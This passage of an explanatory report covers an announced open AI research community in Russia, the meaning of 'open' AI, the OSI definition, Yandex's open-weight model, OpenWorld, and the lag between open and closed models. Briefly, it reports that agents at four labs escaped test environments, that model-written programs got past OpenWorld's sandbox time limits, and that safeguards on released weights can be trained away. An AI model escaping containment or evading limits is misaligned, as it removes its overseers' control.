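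Clean copies don't exist for real video, so the researchers used vision-language models, which process images together with text. They gave a model each frame with an instruction to ignore the background and focus on the robot arm, then used its internal description of the frame as the prediction target. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, success rates rose up to sixfold. The policy needed at most 16 labelled examples per task, alongside 5,000 unlabelled ones.

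Results depended heavily on the vision-language model, with Molmo doing best and the newer Gemma-3 worst in more than 29,000 trial runs. Nikulin and colleagues used the true actions to pick the best settings, which they acknowledge may be impractical outside a simulation. A team with no labels would therefore have trouble choosing a model, and the sixfold gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect.

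### Releases and their use by others

The group published code or data with most of this work. Katakomba's code and datasets are under the NetHack General Public License, the same licence as the game. XLand-MiniGrid and the XLand-100B code are under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The XLand-100B data is under CC BY-SA 4.0, which requires credit and the same licence on adapted versions. Polubarov and colleagues released the first Vintix datasets with the tools for collecting more, and they list the larger Vintix II dataset as open too.

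XLand-MiniGrid has the best evidence of outside use. Nikulin and colleagues name four other software projects that had already adopted it: Stoix, varibad_jax, MetaLearnCuriosity and ARLBench.

Three papers from 2026 cite the group's work on latent actions. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* and *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* cite the 2025 paper on distractors, and *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* cites that paper and two others by the group. These citations show that researchers in the field know the results, but not that they use the code.

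Kurenkov has also tried something like a community before, on a small scale. In October 2024 he wrote to a reinforcement-learning mailing list to announce an open collection of papers on in-context learning and invite contributions (Kurenkov, 2024, *Awesome In-Context Reinforcement Learning*). He signed the post with the dunnolab.ai address. A shared reading list is much easier to run than a research community, but it shows an interest in organising one.

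### Whether this work counts as planning

The Vintix agents don't plan in the sense of working out in advance what sequences of actions would lead to. They choose the next action directly from the history in their input. Polubarov and colleagues themselves group Vintix II with imitation-based methods and treat methods that build world models for planning as a separate family.

The format of Vintix II's input supports this. Each piece of experience consists of an observation, an action and a reward. The original method also included the next observation, but Polubarov and colleagues left it out because it made no difference to performance. The pieces are also shuffled, so the model can't tell from its input what situation an action led to, only what reward it earned. That seems to be enough for the model to recognise a task and do better at it.

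If someone moves the loading bay, an in-context agent can adapt without retraining, but unlike a planner, it has to make some attempts first unless someone shows it examples. This is a serious drawback if a failed attempt destroys a crate, but fine if it only wastes a few seconds.

On a broader definition, an agent could be planning if it uses a world model hidden in its weights to compare possible futures. The theorem about capable agents doesn't establish whether Vintix does this, for the reasons already given. The Vintix experiments measured scores and how widely the chosen actions varied, and neither measurement would show whether the agent was comparing futures internally.

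The latent action models come closer to planning because they include a one-step world model, a network that predicts the next frame from the current one and a code. Another team could use a similar network for planning, but the group uses it only to produce the codes, and the finished policy acts without it.

The XLand tasks would be more useful for planning research than the agents trained on them so far. The tasks require several actions in the right order, and a wrong move can make the goal unreachable, so looking ahead should help most there. The recordings also contain the data needed to train a world model, including many of the early mistakes that expert recordings leave out. But the agent sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid at a time, so a world model trained on the recordings would have to keep track of what lies outside that patch.

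## What "open" means for AI research

Another team could train such a world model without asking Kurenkov's group, because the group published its recordings. If it had published only a paper about them, many people would still have called the work open. The word covers at least eight things, and a project can share some and keep the rest secret:

| What is open | What an outsider can do | What may still be impossible |
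|---|---|---|
| Paper | Inspect the method and the reasoning | Finding a programming error behind a result |
| Code | Inspect the method, modify it and run it on other data | Reproducing the result, if the data is secret |
| Weights | Run the model and modify it by further training | Finding out what the model learned from |
| Training data | Look for gaps and mistakes, and train a different model | Reproducing the original without its training code |
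| Test environment | Try any agent on the same tasks | Knowing how the original agent got its score |
| Evaluation results | Look for failed runs and unfair comparisons | Confirming the results without running the tests again |
| Membership | Take part, and see unfinished work | Changing the project's priorities |
| Decision-making | Help to steer the project | Reproducing its work, if the code is secret |

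For agents, the test environment includes the program that decides whether the agent succeeded. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate desktop software, compared a language model that judged from screenshots or a record of the agent's actions with a program that inspected the final state of the software. The language model could miss small but serious errors that the program could catch. An agent might, for example, save a spreadsheet that looks right on screen but contains a number where there should be a formula. If a company publishes only a score, outsiders can't tell which mistakes its judge would overlook.

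Full results are useful for the same reason. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects detailed records of reinforcement-learning runs, not just final scores. Its co-authors include an Alexander Nikulin, very probably the one who works with Kurenkov. *WorldFoundry* (2026), an open catalogue with 270 world-model entries and 74 benchmarks, records separately whether a model is listed, whether it runs, and whether anyone has validated its performance.

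Decision-making is easy to forget because a project can publish everything else without giving outsiders a say in its decisions. Plone, an open-source system for managing websites, has a public roadmap. Plone Conference's *How a contributor-led open-source platform decides what it becomes* (2026) describes how contributors asked for comments on a proposal about AI even though the work would not be part of the core product. If a research community leaves such choices to its founders, outsiders can copy its code and develop the copy differently, but they can't decide how the original develops.

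### Licences

Anyone can read code on a public website, but copyright normally prevents them from reusing it without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission in advance. Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, lets people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Katakomba, the NetHack datasets from Kurenkov's group, has a copyleft licence.

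The choice of licence matters for a community that wants to be an alternative to closed AI. A large company could take Apache-licensed planning code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product. Most copyleft licences would require the company to share its improvements if it distributed the program, but not if it ran the program on its own servers and sold access, which is how companies usually offer closed models. A few licences, such as the GNU Affero General Public License, cover that case too.

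### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a definition of open-source AI in October 2024, after two years of work. According to the summary in InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024), an open-source AI system is one that people may freely use, study, modify and share.

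With ordinary software, those freedoms require the source code, in the form a programmer would edit. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* list what takes its place for a trained model: the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the model, the weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. The treatment of data depends on its legal position:

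- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
- **Public data**, such as videos on a website. The developer must say where to find it.
- **Obtainable data**, such as recordings for sale by a robot maker. The developer must say where to get it, even if it costs money.
- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records. The developer must describe it in detail, including how they collected it.

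The descriptions must be good enough that "a skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system" from the same or similar data, according to a 2024 draft quoted in Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024).

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, but these models failed because parts were missing, the legal terms were too restrictive, or both. The OSI treats these results as a trial and does not certify models.

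The main dispute is about the data that developers may withhold. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called this a gap that somebody will eventually have to fill. Critics argue that a model gets its behaviour from its data, so nobody can fully study or reproduce the model without it. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a trained model don't usually start from its original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Sharing the data can also be a legal problem, because European law has exceptions that let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it, as All Things Open points out.

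Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* notes that the OSI's definition is awkward for companies that release models but say little about their training data. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, complained in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that a single standard fits badly and that the OSI should have described a spectrum.

The OSI is right about the most common kind of modification. To adapt a warehouse robot's policy to a new building, a team needs the weights and some new recordings, but not the old ones. But secret data is a bigger problem for planning than for many other uses. Kim and colleagues designed a certificate that tests whether to trust a planner's choice, and it depends on how well the training data covers the actions being compared. If the recordings are secret, users can't calculate that coverage and may discover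 the gaps only when the robot fails. They couldn't work out from a general description, such as "10,000 hours of warehouse video", how often a robot reversed down a ramp. So a planner could meet the definition and be easy to modify, but outsiders would still struggle to know when to rely on it.

### Alice AI Foundation LLM

In September 2026, the month of the reported announcement, the Russian internet company Yandex released a language model called Alice AI Foundation LLM. It has 80 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at any moment, which makes it fast. The computer still has to hold all 80 billion in memory, which takes about 160 GB at the usual two bytes per weight, or 40 GB if the user compresses each weight to half a byte.

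*«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (CNews, 2026) describes the model as an experimental version on which Yandex is testing design choices for a future reasoning model. That future model is meant to let Alice, the company's assistant, carry out tasks for users. The released version is pretrained, meaning it has learned from a large body of text but has not had the further training that turns a model into a finished assistant. It is not a planning system, though a developer could build one around it that writes plans as text.

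The model is licensed under Apache 2.0. Yandex also published two tests of factual knowledge so that others can compare models. One of them, HardMultiQA, came from anonymised questions that people had asked Alice, according to *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (Открытые системы, 2026). CNews reports that on tests of this kind the new model does about as well as Yandex's previous closed model, which has three times as many weights.

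Outsiders can repeat that comparison for any model they can run, but without the training data they can't rule out that Yandex's model had an advantage. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* that the company trained the model on its own data. If that data included questions like those in HardMultiQA, the model may have been unusually well prepared for the test.

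Yandex trained the model on 18 trillion tokens and has not disclosed the cost, according to *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report by the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik news agency. The press accounts mention no release of the training data or code. On this evidence, the model has open weights, a permissive licence and open tests. The Russian headlines call it open source, but it would not meet the OSI's definition unless Yandex also published its training code and a proper account of the data.

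### OpenWorld

OpenWorld is an open-source framework for world models written as code. The planning test in which a code model matched the true rules comes from the framework's 2026 paper, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, by James Schwoebel and ten co-authors.

The user describes a world's state, possible actions, plain-language rules, goals, and conditions that must always hold, such as that no quantity falls below zero. A language model then writes a program that computes the next state from any state and action. OpenWorld accepts the program only if it has the right form and completes trial runs without breaking the conditions. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

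One of the test worlds is a software team that can ship a feature, fix bugs or tidy up its code. Shipping adds to the team's "debt" of untidy code and creates one new bug for every four points of debt, rounded down. If the debt is 9 after a feature ships, the feature adds two bugs. Anyone who wonders why a planner chose to tidy up first can read this rule in a line of the program, which they couldn't do if the world model were stored in a network's weights.

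Across three small worlds, the accepted programs correctly predicted every step of all 24 test sequences, each 20 steps long. A language model that predicted each state directly got none of the 24 completely right. In the software world, the program ran about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took about three seconds per step. The program was still always right in states with numbers ten times larger than normal, while a network trained on 10,000 examples got none of them right.

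This comparison favours the program, because its author had the rules in words and the network had to infer them. Schwoebel and colleagues therefore ran another test in which both had only recorded examples. The program's accuracy fell to 43% on normal states, close to the network's 40%. With the larger numbers, the program's accuracy stayed at 43%, while the network's fell to zero.

The method also had trouble with complicated worlds. The programs were right every time with 4 interacting rules, but only 53% of the time with 8 and 15% with 16. The language model that wrote them had 7 billion weights, which is small for 2026, so a stronger one might cope with more rules. The term "verified" also somewhat overstates the result, since the checks show that a program runs and meets the stated conditions, not that it has the rules right. In one test with a weaker language model, every program passed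 the checks but none was fully correct.

In the paper's main experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues used the programs to produce training examples. They trained a language model on 128 puzzles, each with a hidden rule for changing a list of numbers, and tested it on 60 puzzles with new rules. It solved 40%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the same puzzles with scrambled answers. But after training on 164 programming worlds, a model's first-attempt success rate on a standard programming test fell from 78% to 70%.

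OpenWorld is more open than Alice AI Foundation LLM in almost every way. The code, tests, scripts and raw results are in one public repository, and an automatic check warns if the paper's numbers no longer match the stored results. Many experiments ran on a laptop with downloadable models, so they are inexpensive to repeat. The index also lists the numbers of the experiments that the paper left out, some because they had been superseded and others because their results were negative.

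The project is less clearly open as a community. Many of the paper's authors contribute to OpenWorld. They ran their own simulations and suggested improvements, which is useful testing but not independent confirmation. The paper also doesn't explain who decides what goes into the framework. Schwoebel and colleagues used Claude, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, to write the framework, run the experiments and draft the paper. Others can rerun the experiments without Claude, but the project would have to change how it works if it lost access to the model.

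### The announced community

Nobody can yet compare the reported community with these two projects, because no code, data, licence or membership rules from it have been found. For now, "open" describes only what its founders reportedly intend.

### Checking results

Supporters of openness argue that it lets outsiders check results, and OpenWorld is a good example. Schwoebel and colleagues have since changed the planning test's script to count unreadable replies, so anyone who reruns it can see how far these explain the language model's score of zero. Outsiders could not have checked this if the paper had given only the score.

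Researchers who are allowed to check a result may not do so, and rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it. Public tests can also become less useful, because the questions may get into the training data of later models and raise those models' scores without improving their ability.

Test makers can deal with the last problem by keeping some questions secret or by publishing a program that generates new ones, as XLand-MiniGrid does. The shortage of people willing to check is harder to solve. Cost probably matters most, since many people can repeat an experiment on a laptop but very few can repeat a training run on 18 trillion tokens.

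### Saving effort

Openness should also keep teams from repeating each other's work. Yandex, for example, built its earlier Alice AI LLM, introduced in October 2025, from open-source weights, according to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*.

Less than a year later, Yandex trained Alice AI Foundation LLM from scratch. Repeating work can teach people how to do it, which is Oseledets's argument for building models in Russia. It can also expose mistakes. In another OpenWorld experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues compared 30 programs written for the same worlds and found every wrong prediction by looking for disagreement with the majority. They warn that this would fail if most programs misread a rule in the same way.

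Another objection is that shared parts often don't fit together. *SolarWM*, an open project from September 2026 for building video world models, lists some of the reasons. Datasets differ in time scale, camera geometry, image quality and types of motion, and video generators represent their data in different ways. Simply mixing the datasets gives a model inconsistent examples to learn from. To address these problems, *SolarWM* provides open data and a single training method for different generators, and *WorldFoundry* provides a common interface for the models in its catalogue.

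That reply seems sufficient if someone will maintain the common formats, which is dull work but well suited to a community. The savings are greatest for expensive materials that a team would learn little from remaking, such as the recordings in XLand-100B.

### Dependence on one company

The third argument is that openness protects researchers from losing access. In July 2026, Alexander Vedyakhin of Russia's AI Alliance, an industry association, presented open source as a way for developers and researchers to use large Russian models without relying on foreign ones (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin*, 2026).

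Apache 2.0 gives strong protection here because its copyright permission is irrevocable. If Yandex deleted its own copy of the model, everyone who had downloaded it could continue to use it. Access that an authority grants is less secure. Богдан Герцен (2026), in *Путин поручил обеспечить сбор данных для обучения российских ИИ-моделей*, reports that Vladimir Putin has ordered the Russian government to set up, by 1 March 2027, a way for scientists to use domestic models in their research. This could help many researchers, but the government could later end their access.

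The weakness of the argument is that a released model becomes outdated. Yandex has published an experimental version and could keep the finished reasoning model closed. Few users of the open version could afford to train a successor, so most would depend on Yandex again once they needed something better. They could still retrain the open version for new tasks, which would leave them much better off than customers of a closed service that shuts down.

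### Misuse and recall

Developers can't take back weights they have published, which protects researchers but is also the main argument against releasing them. If the owner of a closed model discovers that it helps people break into computers, they can change it, block users or turn it off. A developer who has published the weights can only release a safer version and ask people to switch. Criminals won't switch, and they can often remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

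Planning makes this more serious because the user chooses the goal. A planner that can find a route to any goal is useful to a robotics laboratory, and could be useful to a criminal for the same reason. Public oversight also becomes harder. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, apenwarr (2026) asks how regulation should work when no single company controls the most capable systems.

A licence can't solve this. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source leaves out safety and requires terms that preserve the freedom to use a model. A licence that banned military use, for example, would not qualify as open source, and criminals would ignore the ban anyway.

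A common reply is that closed systems are dangerous too. In the summer of 2026, four major AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments, as Tom Sanchez recounts in Planetizen's *When AI goes rouge*. These cases show that keeping weights secret is not enough to keep agents under control. It doesn't follow that publishing the weights would be safer, because nobody can shut down every copy of a released agent the way a laboratory can shut down its own.

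A stronger reply is that a project can release its work in stages. A grid world, a scoring program or a set of simulated robot recordings is of little use to a criminal, but the weights of an agent that is good at operating computers could be very useful. A community could publish the low-risk material immediately and hold back the weights until it had tested the agent, though it would then be less than fully open.

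It would also have to tell users what its safeguards cover, because they would run the software on their own machines. OpenWorld runs model-written programs in a restricted area of the computer, but Schwoebel and colleagues warn that this protects against accidents, not deliberate attacks. Model-written programs twice got past the time limits in an earlier version.

The agents that Kurenkov's group has released so far, which control simulated machines, are at the safer end of this range. The community would face a much harder decision if it built agents that could plan and act on other people's computers.

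## Whether an open community can rival the large companies

Whether the community could build such agents depends on what its founders mean by an "alternative" to closed AI. They might want to match the best closed systems, supply tools and tests that every researcher can use, or work on methods that the large companies neglect. A community could attempt all three, but matching the best systems probably takes hundreds of millions of dollars, while a useful test environment can cost less than one engineer's salary.

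### How far open models are behind

The gap is usually measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored leading open-weight models on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

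The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown daily since because no better open model has appeared. Comparing models on their release dates is fairer but shows no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026.

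Most other measurements show a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's results since 2025, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) covers the group's test of cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

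| Measurement | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Tests with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
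| Tests with private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

The gap on private questions suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because the training data includes similar questions. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three months is therefore closer to the minimum lag than to the average.

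The furniture test is the most relevant to planning. It uses 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture being assembled to test visual and spatial reasoning, and scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A robot has to recognize which shelf is already in place before it can plan the next step. A seven-month gap in this skill would probably matter more to a planning community that relied on open models than a gap in general knowledge would.

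A few months also matter more when progress is fast. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. This "time horizon" measures difficulty and is unrelated to the number of steps a planner looks ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

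In Mozilla's earlier fit to METR's data, the length of the tasks closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open ones can. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means tasks about 2.3 times as long, or roughly 27 hours for closed models and 12 for open ones. Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the difference in the work they can do grows.

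Mozilla also estimated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months, and so would eventually catch up. METR's newer estimate for closed models is about the same pace, so catching up now looks less likely.

How much the gap between open and closed models matters depends on the work. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on one index, at 60% of the price. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* reports that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn the closed companies their revenue. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Both can be true, because a laboratory that needs an agent to write a simulator may do well with a cheaper model that is slightly behind, while one that wants to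 work on the hardest tasks will notice the difference.

### The companies behind open models

These figures are weak evidence of what a community of researchers could do, because companies built the leading open models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives a timeline of 18 key open-weight models, all from companies, starting with Meta's first Llama in February 2023 and ending with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

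For now, the most capable open models are not the most open ones. Lambert separately lists projects that publish their training data and code as well as their weights, including the research institute Ai2, Marin, and EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers. These are much closer to an open research community, but none of their models is in the timeline. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

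Public funding is another option. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. This shows that a group outside the large companies can produce a fully open model if it has access to a supercomputer, but not that it can match the leading companies.

The leaders' budgets are also growing quickly. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this probably pays for serving customers, which a research community would not have to do, but even a small fraction of the total would far exceed any research grant.

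### Whether ideas can replace computing power

Oseledets, the director of AIRI, hoped that clever methods could make up for scarce resources. There is good evidence that methods matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress (better ways of designing and training models) has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he has seen the internal figures. He adds that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates have typically been too high.

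Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point on X, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026). More efficient training can let a model reach a higher level with the same amount of computing or less. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which discusses Kaplan's figure, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more.

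Even 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million GPU hours on the Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers use for training and that performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 1,400 times what Nikulin and colleagues used to make XLand-100B. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each token, training Yandex's Alice AI Foundation LLM took about 3 × 10^23 operations, some 300 times fewer than Kaplan's limit.

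Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits with the importance of algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A community with as many good researchers as a large company but a hundredth of the computing power for experiments would make progress at about one eighth of the speed, since 100^0.45 is about 8. To keep up, it would need about 43 times as many researchers. The exponents are uncertain, so these numbers are only illustrations, but any formula in which the inputs depend on each other gives the same kind of result.

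AI agents can do some of the labour, which may help small groups. Oseledets expects that teams using AI will do work that once took a whole institute. He describes a system from AIRI, Innopolis University and ITMO University that can read the literature, run experiments on cloud servers and draft a paper. But those experiments still use computing power, and the large companies have agents too.

Some good ideas are also hard to recognise on a small budget. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. The small run would take about three days on one H100, and the large one would take about 7 million GPU hours.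 A group that could afford only the small run might reasonably drop the idea. Davidson thinks this does little to slow the large companies, which can test at a larger scale, but a small community lacks that option.

Secrecy also favors the large companies. Anthropic's improvements reduce the cost of a capable model for Anthropic, and others benefit only if the company publishes them or somebody rediscovers them. An open community would publish its improvements, and the companies could use them immediately with far more computing power. That could be very good for the field without narrowing the gap.

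The case for ideas is stronger on narrow tasks. Oseledets gave Sklyuev the example of CADENA, a system by AIRI, SberAI and other researchers that turns a scan of a machine part into an editable design. It carries out one operation, checks how far the result differs from the part, and chooses the next operation. On a specialised test it recovered 91% of the volume, compared with 71% for leading foreign models and 75% for other specialised systems. A second example was OCC-RAG, a family of open models that answer questions about a text. With 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, they did about as well as models two to six times their size.

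Oseledets noted that the OCC-RAG comparison covers particular tasks and tests, and the same is true of CADENA. But narrow tasks are common in planning research. Kim and colleagues, for example, mostly used a very small model to test planning from video. A small team can compete with a large company in such work, at least until the company makes the problem a priority.

### What each kind of alternative would need

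The staff and money columns below are rough estimates. The others follow from the figures above and from earlier projects.

| Aim | Computing power | Data | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best closed systems | Up to about 70 million GPU hours for one model, and more for experiments | Trillions of tokens, and many practice tasks for agents | Hundreds of specialists | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
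| Supply shared tools and tests | From almost nothing to about 50,000 GPU hours | Recordings, or a program that generates tasks | A few researchers, and someone to maintain the tools for years | Tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Pursue neglected methods | One GPU to a few dozen, at first | Often small and simulated | A small team that can risk failure | A few salaries |

A volunteer community cannot match the best closed systems unless a government or a large company pays. It could instead start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further for planning. That would cost far less, but the community's best general model would then depend on what Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, chose to release. A Russian community would still rely on a foreign company, though less heavily than it now relies on closed American ones.

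Shared tools look much more achievable. At around $2 per hour to rent a GPU, the computation behind XLand-100B would cost about $100,000, and most test environments need much less computation. Members could also run useful language models on their own machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lag the best models by a year or less.

Designing good tests also still seems to need people. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is slow to confirm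 or difficult to define. A community with good judgement about what a planning test should measure would therefore have a skill the companies can't easily automate yet, though that advantage may not last long given how quickly models are improving.

Researchers could build many more such tests. Private questions show the gap between open and closed models more clearly, but someone independent has to write them and keep them secret. Russian researchers already do related work. For example, AIRI and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology built MIKASA-Robo, a set of tasks that tests different kinds of memory in robots.

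It is harder to say whether planning is neglected. MuZero came from Google DeepMind, and several large companies build video models that could serve as world models. Language agents already write plans as text. The less fashionable parts are checks on whether a planner's predictions are reliable, such as the certificate in CURE, and world models that a person can read. These need little computing power, at least at first, and a company that earns money from finished agents may have less reason to publish them.

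But a method may be neglected because it doesn't work well, and a community could spend years finding that out. If the method did work, the companies would probably adopt it. That would be a success for researchers who want better planning systems, but perhaps not for founders who want a lasting rival to the companies.

### Computing power in Russia

A Russian community would face these costs with less hardware than most. Sanctions have cut Russia off from the advanced Nvidia chips that developers use to train modern models, according to a Reuters report in Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). Russian supercomputers run on outdated GPUs, and the country doesn't make advanced chips. At a Moscow conference in November, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that an electricity shortage was also holding the industry back.

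Some Nvidia chips still reach Russia. AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026) summarises an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which found that at least 300 companies had sent chips worth at least $108 million there. Intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland moved the chips. Yle may have missed many shipments, but the amount it found is about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day. Not all of the chips went to AI research. Ukraine's intelligence agency says that Nvidia components have turned up in drones and cruise missiles.

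The war has also damaged Russia's computers. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex and Sber, Russia's largest bank. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that these sites made up about 11% of the country's data-centre capacity. Most services are running again, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

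A community should take the data loss seriously, but it is the easiest of these problems to solve, because anyone can keep copies of public code and data in several countries. Open publication would protect the group's work better than a single Russian cloud service could.

Oseledets thinks Russia is a few months behind China and could catch up by the end of 2027, but according to Reuters, Moscow can't catch up with China or the United States. Oseledets said Russian researchers could compete with leading laboratories "in all" areas, and singled out mathematical methods and ways of making networks more efficient. He roughly estimates that the number of Russian specialists in basic AI models has grown tenfold since 2021.

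The interview gives no measurements behind the estimate of a few months, and the available evidence doesn't support it for the largest models. Lambert's timeline includes several Chinese companies but no Russian one. Yandex may be preparing a stronger model than Alice AI Foundation LLM, but catching up within 13 months would require a very large increase in computing power or unusually good new methods. The estimate is more believable for small models and narrow tasks, which is also where Oseledets offers results.

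People may be as scarce as chips. The Moscow Times describes a general labour shortage in Russia, caused by demographic decline and worsened by the war and the departure of skilled workers. Oseledets plays down emigration, saying that some people leave and always have. Emigration might even help an online community, because former colleagues abroad could contribute code and would often have better access to hardware. But they may not want to join a community that presents itself as Russian.

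### Russian companies and the state

Much of the support for open AI in Russia comes from large companies. Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the supervisory board of the industry's AI Alliance, is first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. The AI Alliance quotes him as saying that Yandex has published more than a thousand open-source projects, 52 of them in machine learning and AI. T-Technologies, which includes the bank where Kurenkov's group built its first tools, has released models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

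Under Vedyakhin's plan, a team with enough technical resources would build agents on a finished model instead of paying to train its own. This would suit a planning community with little money, but it would also make the community depend on large technology companies. That would be a problem if the founders object to such companies in general, but not if they object only to closed models or only to foreign ones.

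Sber has also opened a laboratory with ITMO for systems in which several agents work together. Тетерин (2026), in *Новый шаг в ИИ. В России открыли лабораторию мультиагентного интеллекта*, reports that it will use small language models to make teams of agents faster, more compact and cheaper, and that it plans to publish its benchmarks and software tools. Multi-agent systems also need planning to divide up the work and order the steps. The laboratory could therefore do much of what the community wants to do, with a bank's funding, or it could equally be a useful partner. It opened only in October, so there is little published work to judge it by.

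The state wants AI that foreigners can't switch off. In November, Putin said Russia must not end up where somebody presses a button and everything stops working (*Vedomosti*, *Путин: РФ не должна попасть в ситуацию с ИИ, когда ее отсекают от технологий*, 2026). His order to give scientists access to domestic models by 1 March 2027 is part of the same policy. Герцен reports that the government will also organise central collection of scientific and technical information to train large Russian models, and may introduce special legal rules for AI projects in Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea.

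Better access to models would help a community whose members can't pay for them. Planning researchers would gain much more from the models' weights than from a chat service. A central collection of scientific papers would do little for robot planning, which needs recordings of actions and their results.

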